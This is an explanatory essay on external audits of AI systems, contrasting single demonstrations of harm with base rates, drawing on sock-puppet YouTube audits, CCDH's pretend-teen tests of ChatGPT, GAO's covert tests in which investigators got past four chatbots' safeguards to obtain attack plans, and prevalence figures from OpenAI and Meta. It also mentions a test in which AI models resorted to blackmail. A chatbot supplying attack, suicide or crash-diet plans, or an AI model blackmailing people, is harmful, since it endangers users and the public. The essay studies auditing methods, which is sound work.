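# Existence proofs and base rates in external audits of AI systems

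## Outside audits, simulated users and the two questions they raise

In an external audit of an AI system, people who did not build the system test how it behaves, usually without access to its code or usage logs. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators all run these audits. The systems they test include search engines, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the recommendation algorithms that choose what a person sees next on YouTube or X. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) uses a definition from Metaxa and colleagues that fits nearly all of this work: "repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm with inputs and observing the corresponding outputs", with the aim of inferring how the algorithm works inside.

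Independent auditors mostly work from the outside because companies treat their code, training data and user logs as trade secrets. Auditors can usually only choose inputs and see outputs, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access.

Reading an algorithm's code might not reveal how it behaves. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, which had published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what the published part did, and some tried to find out by feeding data into it and watching the result. An algorithm that depends on personal data may also misbehave only on particular data, which nobody can discover by reading the code.

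### From housing testers to sock puppets

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, looked for homes. Later researchers replaced the testers with correspondence studies, in which they sent employers invented CVs that differed only in some signal, such as a name that suggested the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements this way, sending four CVs to each employer. The landlords and employers in these studies never agreed to take part, but as *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023)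 notes, courts have held the classic studies legal.

A sock puppet is a fake account or scripted user that an auditor runs to record how a system treats it. It is the software version of the invented applicant in a correspondence study. Vecchione and colleagues also compare sock puppets to correspondence studies, adding only that sock puppets involve more automation.

Sandvig and colleagues point out that the housing audits tested many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, and so estimated how common discrimination was. The share who turned the Black tester away was a kind of prevalence figure, although it covered only part of the process. (Of more than 100 hiring audits that Quillian and colleagues analysed, only 13 looked at actual job offers.) An algorithm audit, by contrast, usually tests a single platform, and a platform like YouTube has an enormous number of users. How often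 something bad happens there depends on who those users are and what they do, but the auditor has made up the users in the audit.

### The five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit a platform, and later auditors still choose from their list.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | The rules and goals that the designers wrote down | Companies seldom disclose code, and behaviour also depends on data |
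| Non-invasive user audit | Asks real users what they met, or collects it with their consent | What those users experienced in normal use | Causes are hard to isolate, and the sample may miss the people affected |
| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated queries | What the platform returns for a given query | The queries may look nothing like a real user's |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs fake accounts with a computer program | What an account with a given profile and history receives | The users are inventions |
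| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks on the platform | What human testers receive when they follow instructions | Recruiting enough testers costs money |

The code audit has at least one precedent. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that SABRE, the flight-booking system owned by American Airlines, often listed a longer, more expensive American flight first. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that internet companies would make similar disclosures. They preferred the crowdsourced audit among the five designs, largely because they expected US computer-crime law to hinder sock-puppet audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a guide for regulators, lists a sixth method,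 the API audit, in which the auditor gets data through a programming interface that the platform provides.

Auditors use sock puppets because they can control what each simulated user does. In Liu and colleagues' audit, each bot logged in to a YouTube account and watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to half an hour each. It then repeatedly tried one method of getting rid of that topic while the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended. Bots with the same topic differed only in the method they tried, so the researchers could credit the "Not interested" button with removing 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. A survey of real users could hardly have isolated that effect. But Liu and colleagues concede that a sock-puppet audit cannot reflect real-world use as well as an earlier experiment with volunteers did. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls sock puppets "at best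 a proxy" for what individual users do and experience.

Newer sock puppets behave less mechanically. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the US presidential election of November 2024. A language model controlled each account, playing one of 14 personas that the researchers had based on census data and political surveys. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. This addresses the complaint that scripted bots don't behave like any particular kind of person. But the accounts are not a representative sample of X's users, because the researchers gave every persona 80 accounts, however common or rare such people are on the site.

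### Red-teaming and the pretend teenager

Chatbots have brought in a second tradition, red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which an AI system behaves harmfully. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American Cold War exercises used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending "red teams" to probe the security of classified systems. The term spread through AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI companies red-team their own models a good deal, and outsiders red-team them too.

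A red team's purpose is to find flaws, so it should look where flaws are likely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that people traditionally used AI red-teaming to learn what kinds of weakness a system had, and now increasingly use it to produce numbers. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out the unwanted behaviour. Because it is a percentage, readers can easily mistake it for how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

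Posing as a teenager to test a chatbot combines an outside audit with a simulated user. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did this with ChatGPT in 2025. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes how CCDH researchers opened three accounts as 13-year-olds, with 20 prompts for each persona: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one curious about drink and drugs. ChatGPT produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and a suicide plan within 65. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the chats and reported, in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before providing a detailed, personalised plan. CCDH also sent each of the 60 prompts through OpenAI's API 20 times and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as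 harmful.

This is the same method used with the video-watching bot. The auditor invents a user, decides what that user will do, doesn't tell the system that the user is invented, and records how the system treats the user. A video bot can simply record what the platform offers, but a chatbot tester has to say something, and what the tester says strongly influences the chatbot's replies.

Language models now play the teenagers as well, which allows testing on a far larger scale. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, starting from 106 clinician-written scenarios. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria, or 24.9% when an added instruction told them that the user was a teenager. Making simulated users sound like people takes work. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in mental health,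 the model playing the user wrote grammatical essays of several paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Clinicians gave a sample of the *SAFE-Teen* conversations good ratings for realism, but no adolescents checked the conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a simulated user with an assigned vulnerability and intent talked to each of nine chatbots.

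### Can it happen, and how often does it happen?

All of these tests can answer the question "can it happen?". A yes is an existence claim, meaning a claim that a system produces a given behaviour under at least one stated condition. A demonstration that supports the claim is an existence proof. For example, CCDH's diet plan shows that ChatGPT could produce such a plan for an account posing as a 13-year-old, regardless of how many teenagers use ChatGPT.

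Answering "How often does it happen, and to whom?" requires a base rate, also called prevalence, which is how often the behaviour occurs in real use, per stated unit (a response, a conversation, a user) and over a stated period. Sandvig and colleagues distinguished a single case from a widespread pattern in 2014. They wrote that YouTube might recommend a distasteful video to one person for any number of reasons, and that in the case they had in mind, the recommendation was a problem only if it was widespread.

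Sock puppets and red teams have trouble showing how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because they rely on accounts, prompts or scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. For example, Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, ran YouTube accounts that, once data collection began, watched only videos with the word "abortion" in the title, for about ten seconds each. This is a sensible way to study how YouTube handles one topic, but it is very different from how people normally use the site.

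An invented example shows how the two answers can differ. A pharmacy's website chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a month. An auditor poses as a 14-year-old who wants to lose weight with laxatives, runs the script 50 times, and gets unsafe advice 30 times. The chatbot therefore fails on "can it happen?". Suppose the month's logs contain 200 conversations like the script, and the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 60% of them, as it did in the test. That makes 120 unsafe conversations in a million, or about one in 8,300. If the pharmacy and its regulator agreed beforehand to tolerate at most one in 1,000, the chatbot passes on "how often?".

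It may still fail on the question "to whom?". If children under 16 account for 4,000 of the million conversations and all 120 of the unsafe ones, the unsafe rate in their conversations is 3%, thirty times the agreed limit.

The 60% and the one in 8,300 are both correct, but they describe different mixes of conversation. The test distribution is the mix of inputs that a tester uses, here 50 conversations about laxatives. The deployment distribution is the mix that the system meets in real use, here a million conversations, mostly about things like opening hours and repeat prescriptions. Getting from one rate to the other required assuming that real children would get unsafe advice as often as the auditor did. This is called a linking assumption, and it needs a reason behind it. Mock and colleagues found that when their simulated teenager pushed back against a chatbot's refusal instead of accepting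 it, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A tester's failure rate will therefore be too high if the tester pushes harder than real teenagers do, and too low if the tester pushes less.

An audit can also understate harm. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose of children's paracetamol in one conversation out of every 100, that is 10,000 bad answers a month, and an auditor who asks only about laxatives will see none of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that harm may be concentrated in requests that users send all the time but the test hardly covers, so without a linking assumption, even a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on harm in real use.

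Kaur also measured how far apart the two distributions can be by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful prompts, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that a set of hostile prompts could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still be close to what real attackers send. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

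## What a single demonstration proves

Kaur's warning concerned tests that find no harm. A test that does find harm can disprove a claim about a system's safeguards, however odd the test was. When people say that safeguards prevent some harm, they usually mean that the system won't produce it under any conditions. One genuine demonstration of the harm makes that claim false, and it stays false however many later attempts fail, unless the company changes the system.

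The same success doesn't show whether the behaviour is common. If we sort all use of a system into kinds of situation, the base rate is the sum of *w* × *p* over every kind, where *w* is that kind's share of all use and *p* is the probability that the behaviour occurs in it. A demonstration shows that *p* is above zero for one kind. It gives no information about *w*, because the tester chose the situation, and a single success is weak evidence about the size of *p*. For the invented pharmacy chatbot, the auditor could estimate *p* for conversations about laxatives from the 50 runs, but could get *w* only from the month's logs.

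### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, produced four existence proofs in 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to review malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms that April. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They also labelled the platforms A to D at random, and GAO has not revealed which letter stands for which company.

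All four platforms produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO's prompts also triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, content removal or account suspension. The investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common but does not publish. They then checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO acknowledges on the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new. The chatbots contributed speed by putting it together into plans within hours, rather than weeks or months.

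Brinsa (2026), a commentator on chatbots, gives more of the method in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI, using ordinary subscriber accounts as human-operated sock puppets. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, and they succeeded only once they began to improvise. They had decided beforehand to end each test as soon as the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. This cap makes "under 12 hours" a meaningful figure, but because each test stopped at its first success, nobody knows how a second attempt on the same platform would have gone.

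The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, highlights GAO's statements that it tested each platform once and that its sample was not statistically significant. GAO presumably meant that four tests could not support an estimate of how chatbots respond in general. That is true, but the existence claim does not depend on a sample. The limitation matters for ranking the companies, because each platform faced only one scenario and nobody can tell whether the two that helped with a bomb would also have helped with the grid. GAO also warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

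Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". In the written report, GAO said the safeguards triggered and the investigators circumvented them. These descriptions are compatible, though The Stochastic Parrot found that news outlets split over which to lead with. The safeguards did not prevent the outcome, so anyone who had said they would was wrong. They may still slow attackers down. To find out by how much, GAO would have had to run the same scenarios on the same chatbots without safeguards.

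The companies mostly replied that their products had changed since the tests. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Google's objection that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a persistent tester can extract harmful material from a chatbot by lying about why they want it, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

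According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO obtained information from ChatGPT that it considered sufficient for an attack. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI graded each response separately while GAO considered the responses together.

### Why an artificial test can still count

A common complaint about tests like these is that nobody behaves like the tester. Psychologists have had the same argument about laboratory experiments, and Douglas Mook wrote a well-known reply, *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is how well a result carries over to other people and settings. Mook argued that critics demanded it of every experiment, even though many experimenters weren't trying to describe everyday life and some only wanted to know whether something could happen.

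One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys in the 1950s. Harlow gave the infants two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. A leading theory of the time held that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. On that theory, the monkeys should have preferred the wire mother with the milk. The experiment did not resemble life in the wild, but the theory was supposed to hold in the laboratory too, so a failure there counted against it. For Mook, the improved understanding carries over to real life, and there is no need to generalise the number of hours a monkey spends on terry cloth.

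This defence works well for an auditor. A company that says its safeguards prevent a harm is making a claim about every input, so even a strange input can refute it.

Mook accepted that this defence doesn't cover predictions. A pollster who wants to forecast an election needs a representative sample of voters. In an experiment that Michael Argyle and Robert McHenry published in 1971, people who saw someone only briefly judged that person more intelligent with glasses on, but the difference disappeared when they watched the person talk for five minutes. So glasses can sway a judgement of intelligence, but anyone who had used that fact to predict the results of job interviews would have been wrong.

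Some reactions to GAO's tests went from what is possible to what is likely. Hassan said that unless Congress acted, a major attack planned with AI was "a question of when — not if", as Mascaro reports. Four successful tests can't support that forecast on their own, or GAO's statement that misuse of the technology is a "growing" risk. The investigators tested in a single spring, so any evidence of a trend has to come from somewhere else.

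Mook's defence also depends on there being a claim worth refuting. Harlow's result mattered because a serious theory predicted the opposite. Nobody claims that a chatbot can't write an insulting poem on request, so demonstrating that it can refutes nothing. It isn't clear how many people in 2026 still thought that chatbot safeguards were unbreakable, and Anthropic, for one, conceded the general point in its letter to GAO. The more informative part of GAO's result is therefore that the investigators needed only common techniques, ordinary accounts and less than 12 hours per platform.

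### From a demonstration to a risk

An auditor who wants to warn the public needs an argument that starts with the demonstration and ends with somebody coming to harm. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist set out the steps of such an argument in 2025, in an exchange with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic about a test in which AI models resorted to blackmail:

1. Some situation could arise in reality.
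2. In that situation, the system might receive inputs similar to the ones in the test.
3. The system would respond as it did in the test.
4. That response would make the situation worse in some obviously bad way.

All four steps have to hold, so the harm can't be more likely than the least likely step. The two middle steps together are a linking assumption. A test by itself is mainly evidence of how the system responds, and the auditor has to find evidence for the other steps elsewhere.

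Whether the situation could arise depends on what people do, and auditors can look for evidence of that in police records, court cases, surveys and companies' own reports of misuse. Some evidence of this kind exists for GAO's scenarios. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that an AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. So people with violent aims do turn to chatbots, although these cases are too few to show how many do. CCDH needed less evidence on this point for its pretend 13-year-olds, because hardly anyone doubts that some children ask chatbots about dieting.

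To show that the system would receive similar inputs in real use, an auditor would ideally compare the test conversations with real ones, but usually the company holds those. An outsider can instead recruit people who resemble the supposed users, give them a harmless version of the task without a script, and see what they type. GAO made its inputs more plausible by using only common techniques. But professional investigators ran the novice accounts, and they had 24 working hours for each platform. An angry amateur might give up after three refusals or keep trying for a month.

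To find out how the system would respond, the tester should run the same conversation many times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The tester should then change details that ought to make no difference, such as a name or a date. If the behaviour vanishes, the finding is narrower than it looked. Finally, the tester should run the test on the version the public now uses. GAO ran each test once, and ABC News reports that all four companies told it they had improved their models and safeguards since. Neither their assurances nor GAO's results from the spring are evidence of whether the same approach would work now, so somebody would have to repeat the tests. GAO did use undercover accounts, which reduces the worry about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave differently from how it behaves with the public.

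To establish the harm itself, someone has to check whether the output would work and what else stands in its way. GAO did more of this than most auditors do. According to Mascaro, its investigators visited sites and found mistakes. In one case the platform had put roads in the wrong place, and in another there were high walls in the way. The investigators could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Brinsa points out that GAO used "viable" narrowly, to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information. GAO left open whether the attack would succeed, which would also depend on factors like the weather and the police.

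### What makes a demonstration sound

All of this assumes that the demonstration is sound. Something that has happened once can happen, even if it never happens again, but other people need a way to confirm that it did happen. The best way is for someone else to set up the same conditions and get the same behaviour. For a chatbot, the tester must keep the prompts, date, model version and settings, and report how many repeats succeeded. CCDH came closer to this standard than GAO did, since it sent each prompt 20 times.

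GAO had a good reason not to publish everything, because instructions for repeating its tests would also help people misuse the systems. The usual solution is to let the company, or a third party that both sides trust, repeat the test confidentially. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but Anthropic still said it could not verify them. A description of the findings may not have been enough, because a company needs the conversation itself to check a claim about it.

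Correct scoring matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts, all of which fail, and an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. The tester will count about five successes, and an existence claim based on any of them is false. Someone who knows the subject should read every supposed success before anyone announces it, partly because an alarming reply can be factually wrong. A bomb squad commander's assessment of one bomb plan is more useful evidence than another hundred unchecked plans.

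The tester should also keep a full record, including every failed attempt and each complete conversation. The failures show how much effort a success took. GAO's prepared prompts failed, for instance, which suggests that the safeguards would stop someone who copied prompts from published studies and then gave up. The complete conversations show what the tester and the chatbot each contributed. If the tester supplied the dangerous details and the chatbot corrected the grammar, the test shows only that the chatbot can edit. It also helps to write down in advance what will count as a success, as GAO did with its stopping rule, because a tired tester may otherwise accept a weaker result.

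Lastly, an audit has to compare the result with what a person could get without the system. If someone with a search engine could put together the same plan in the same afternoon, the chatbot added nothing to the danger. GAO concedes that the information was already available, so its case depends on the time saved, hours instead of weeks or months. This may be GAO's most important figure, but its covert tests did not measure it, because the investigators used a chatbot in all four.

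To measure the time saved, researchers could give two groups the same task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. One group would have the internet and a chatbot, and the other only the internet. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. CCDH's findings also need a comparison with the open web, where a 13-year-old can find crash diets, to show whether ChatGPT makes the diets easier to get or harder to resist.

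### Attackers and accidents

How much weight one success deserves depends a great deal on who would bring about the condition. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot reveals other customers' prescriptions whenever someone types a certain string of 40 random characters. No ordinary customer will ever type it, so the *w* for that situation is practically zero, and years of logs might not contain a single case. But a thief who learned the string would type it every day.

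Suppose instead that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose only when a customer mentions two particular rare medicines in the same message. Nobody wants this to happen, so it will happen only when such a customer comes along by chance. If that is likely to take 20 years, the pharmacy can reasonably fix other things first. An auditor could demonstrate either fault in a minute, and the two demonstrations would look equally alarming.

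An attacker creates the situation on purpose and chooses the inputs, so the first two of nostalgebraist's steps become much easier to defend. A tester's unusual inputs are still relevant if an attacker would look for exactly those inputs. Attackers can also share what works, so only the first has to search for it.

American defence officials made this objection in 2018, when GAO reviewed the cybersecurity of new weapon systems. CyberScoop reported that officials believed their systems were secure and "discounted some test results as unrealistic", even though the testers had broken in with simple techniques. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. If anything, the tests were too gentle. According to the public radio station KETR, the testers could not freely attack contractors' systems, and they could not spend months or years on an attack, as a foreign intelligence service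 could.

The argument from attackers holds only if some people want to do the harm and the weak point is worth their trouble to find. In such cases, the useful things to measure are how much time, skill and money an attacker would need and how likely the company is to notice, not the rate in ordinary use. GAO's tests give a rough first estimate of the time needed, at least for skilled investigators. The evidence on detection is mixed. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had ended. By then the investigators had their information, although a suspension that late might still help the police find a real attacker.

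Many cases fall somewhere between an attack and an accident. A teenager who wants a crash diet isn't an attacker in the usual sense, but may well keep rephrasing a question until the chatbot answers it. Mock and colleagues found that pushing back in this way made several kinds of failure more common. An attacker can also arrange some of what looks like an accident. In the blackmail test that nostalgebraist criticised, an AI model came across a combination of facts in a company's emails that would seldom occur by chance. But nostalgebraist also pointed out that an attacker might plant similar text for a model to read. Such a combination is therefore a risk if the model reads incoming mail and somebody has a reason to send it.

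## What a base rate is, and how the unit counted changes it

For harms that nobody sets out to cause, the rate in ordinary use matters a great deal, but people often state it too loosely for anyone to check. "The chatbot gives unsafe advice 1% of the time" could mean 1% of its replies, of its conversations or of its customers. A complete base rate has five parts:

- the event, such as recommending laxatives for weight loss
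- the unit, such as a response, a conversation or a user
- the population, such as all customers or only those under 16
- the period, such as a week or a month
- the scoring rule, meaning how somebody decides whether the event happened

A complete statement for the invented pharmacy chatbot would be "In one month, 120 of 1,000,000 conversations with customers of all ages contained advice that a pharmacist, using written criteria, judged unsafe."

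People tend to forget that a change in the scoring rule can move a rate even when nothing has changed for users. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave the same explanation for an increase in violent content on Facebook. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need the samples to confirm it. Meta also plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence, so its future figures may not be comparable with its old ones.

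### One YouTube audit, several rates

In a large sock-puppet audit of YouTube, the base rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, tested whether YouTube leads people towards extreme political content. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with the same political leaning. The leanings ranged from very left to very right. Each puppet then started from one of the training videos and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, as if autoplay were on.

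The researchers checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels that earlier researchers had compiled, in categories including conspiracy theories, the alt-right and QAnon. None of these channels were used in the training.

| What is counted | Share that was problematic, or that met a problematic channel |
|---|---|
| Recommendations at the first step | 1.2% |
| Recommendations at the tenth step, the peak | 2.5% |
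| Recommendations over the whole trail | about 1.1% |
| Left and centre puppets | 32% |
| All puppets | 36.1% |
| Very-right puppets | 40% |

One journalist could report that YouTube hardly ever recommends these channels, and another that it recommends them to more than a third of users. Both could cite this audit. (The second journalist would have to remember that the "users" were puppets, which the paper's own abstract does not make clear.)

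A large share of accounts can receive at least one problematic recommendation even when only a small share of recommendations are problematic. If each recommendation has a probability *p* of being problematic, independently of the others, then the chance that *n* recommendations include at least one problematic one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2.5% and *n* at 20, this is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

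That is close to what Haroon and colleagues found, but mostly by luck. The 2.5% was a peak, and over the whole trail the puppets received about 90,000 problematic recommendations out of 8 million, or 1.1%. Each puppet also received about 80 recommendations, not 20. From those numbers, the formula predicts that about 60% of puppets would encounter a problematic channel. Only 36% did, so the problematic recommendations must have been concentrated among fewer puppets, which received about two and a half each on average.

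One would expect bunching from a recommender like YouTube's, which chooses the next recommendation partly from what the account has just watched. A puppet that lands on a conspiracy channel will probably see more conspiracy videos, while a puppet watching ordinary news clips may never see any. The problematic share also differed by political leaning, at about 1.4% for the very-right puppets and 0.9% for the left ones, but this gap is too small to account for much of the bunching. When harmful items bunch like this, fewer people see any than the formula predicts, and those who do see more of them.

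The scoring rule mattered here too, because it counted any channel missing from the lists as harmless. The full lists, which also included unproblematic channels, covered 37.9% of the channels the puppets saw at the first step but only 21.6% at the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the problem. But their problematic categories included "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", and a reader who doesn't object to such channels would want a lower figure.

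None of these percentages is a base rate for YouTube's real users, who, unlike the puppets, don't follow every recommendation.

### Averages and concentrated harm

Suppose two video sites each have 10,000 users, and each user watches 1,000 videos in a month. On each site, 5,000 of the 10 million views are of videos that promote anorexia, so the rate per view is 0.05%. On the first site, 5,000 people see one such video each. On the second, 50 people see 100 each.

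The rate per view is the same for both sites. The rate per user makes the second site look far safer, because only 0.5% of its users saw any of the videos, compared with 50% on the first. Most doctors would worry more about the 50 people on the second site who saw them. To find them, an auditor needs the whole distribution: how many users saw one video, how many saw ten and how many saw a hundred. The number of harmful videos seen by the most exposed 1% of users is a simpler figure that would also help.

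The harm also depends on who those users are. Haroon and colleagues expect problematic recommendations to do the most harm to people who are already susceptible to them. A hundred videos about extreme dieting would annoy most adults but could endanger a teenager with an eating disorder.

### Small shares of 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

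These are small shares of a very large number of users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. From that figure, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal intent. The percentage is more useful for comparing ChatGPT with another service, and the number of people for deciding how much help to provide.

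The rates per message are lower. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate per user, presumably because even someone in a crisis sends many messages about other things. The two rates for suicide can't be compared directly, because OpenAI changed the event as well as the unit. The 0.15% of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

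The period counted also changes the rate. If the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, 0.15% of a stable user base would be affected in a year. If they were different people every week, it would be 7.8%. For 800 million users, those rates mean 1.2 million and about 62 million people. The actual number must lie somewhere between, and a weekly rate can't narrow it down.

OpenAI calls these initial estimates that may change materially. Its detection system cannot catch most of the real cases without also raising some false alarms. Suppose 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system wrongly flagged another 0.05%. An uncorrected count would be 0.07%, more than three times the true rate. Missed cases would lower the count.

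OpenAI counted users who showed signs of distress, but that distress may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week. To find out whether ChatGPT makes this more likely, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

The estimates also don't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people. OpenAI said that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in real mental health conversations by 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself. It did publish a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, in which the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time. Readers can't apply the remaining 8% to the 560,000 people and conclude that ChatGPT fails about 45,000 of them a week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. It warns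 that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real number could be much lower, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to calculate it.

### Counting views or asking users

Social media companies have argued about units for longer than chatbot companies have. Facebook publishes a figure it calls prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate.

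Facebook (2019) makes a good case for counting views. It argues that content does harm by being seen, so a post that nobody sees matters less than one that goes viral. Its staff sample views and label those that show rule-breaking content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The method also covers harmful posts that Facebook never detected, whereas a count of removals omits them and may rise simply because users are posting more harmful content. When news stories based on leaked documents criticised Facebook's handling of hate speech, Facebook (2021) replied that hate speech made up only 5 in every 10,000 views, and called this measure, prevalence, "the most important metric".

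In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, released its first figures for bullying and harassment. It estimated that such content accounted for 14 to 15 of every 10,000 views on Facebook and 5 to 6 on Instagram, according to Reuters' *Facebook gives estimate of bullying, harassment on its platforms for first time* (2021). Meta noted that the figures exclude content it removes only after a user reports it, as Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* explains. This is a serious gap for bullying, because a stranger often can't tell an insult from a joke between friends.

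A few months earlier, in June and July 2021, Instagram had surveyed a random sample of its users. Slides describing the survey became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). The survey asked each user whether each of five problems, from a list of 22, had happened in the last seven days. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said someone had bullied them on Instagram that week, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

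Arturo Bejar, who led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram, believes companies should publish this kind of survey. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances within a single week. He accused Meta of answering every report of harm by citing prevalence, which depends on a narrow definition of harm.

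Bejar's case is strong because much of what hurts people breaks no rule. By 2015, Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems users reported did not violate its policies. In half of the cases teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A reviewer labelling a sample of views would pass all of it. Whether a private message is unwanted also depends on the person who receives it, and Instagram's survey found that 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances got them in private messages.

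User reports can't fill the gap, because few users who have a bad experience report it. Bejar told Meta's leaders in 2021 that 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram each week, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report the content and about 100 would get it taken down.

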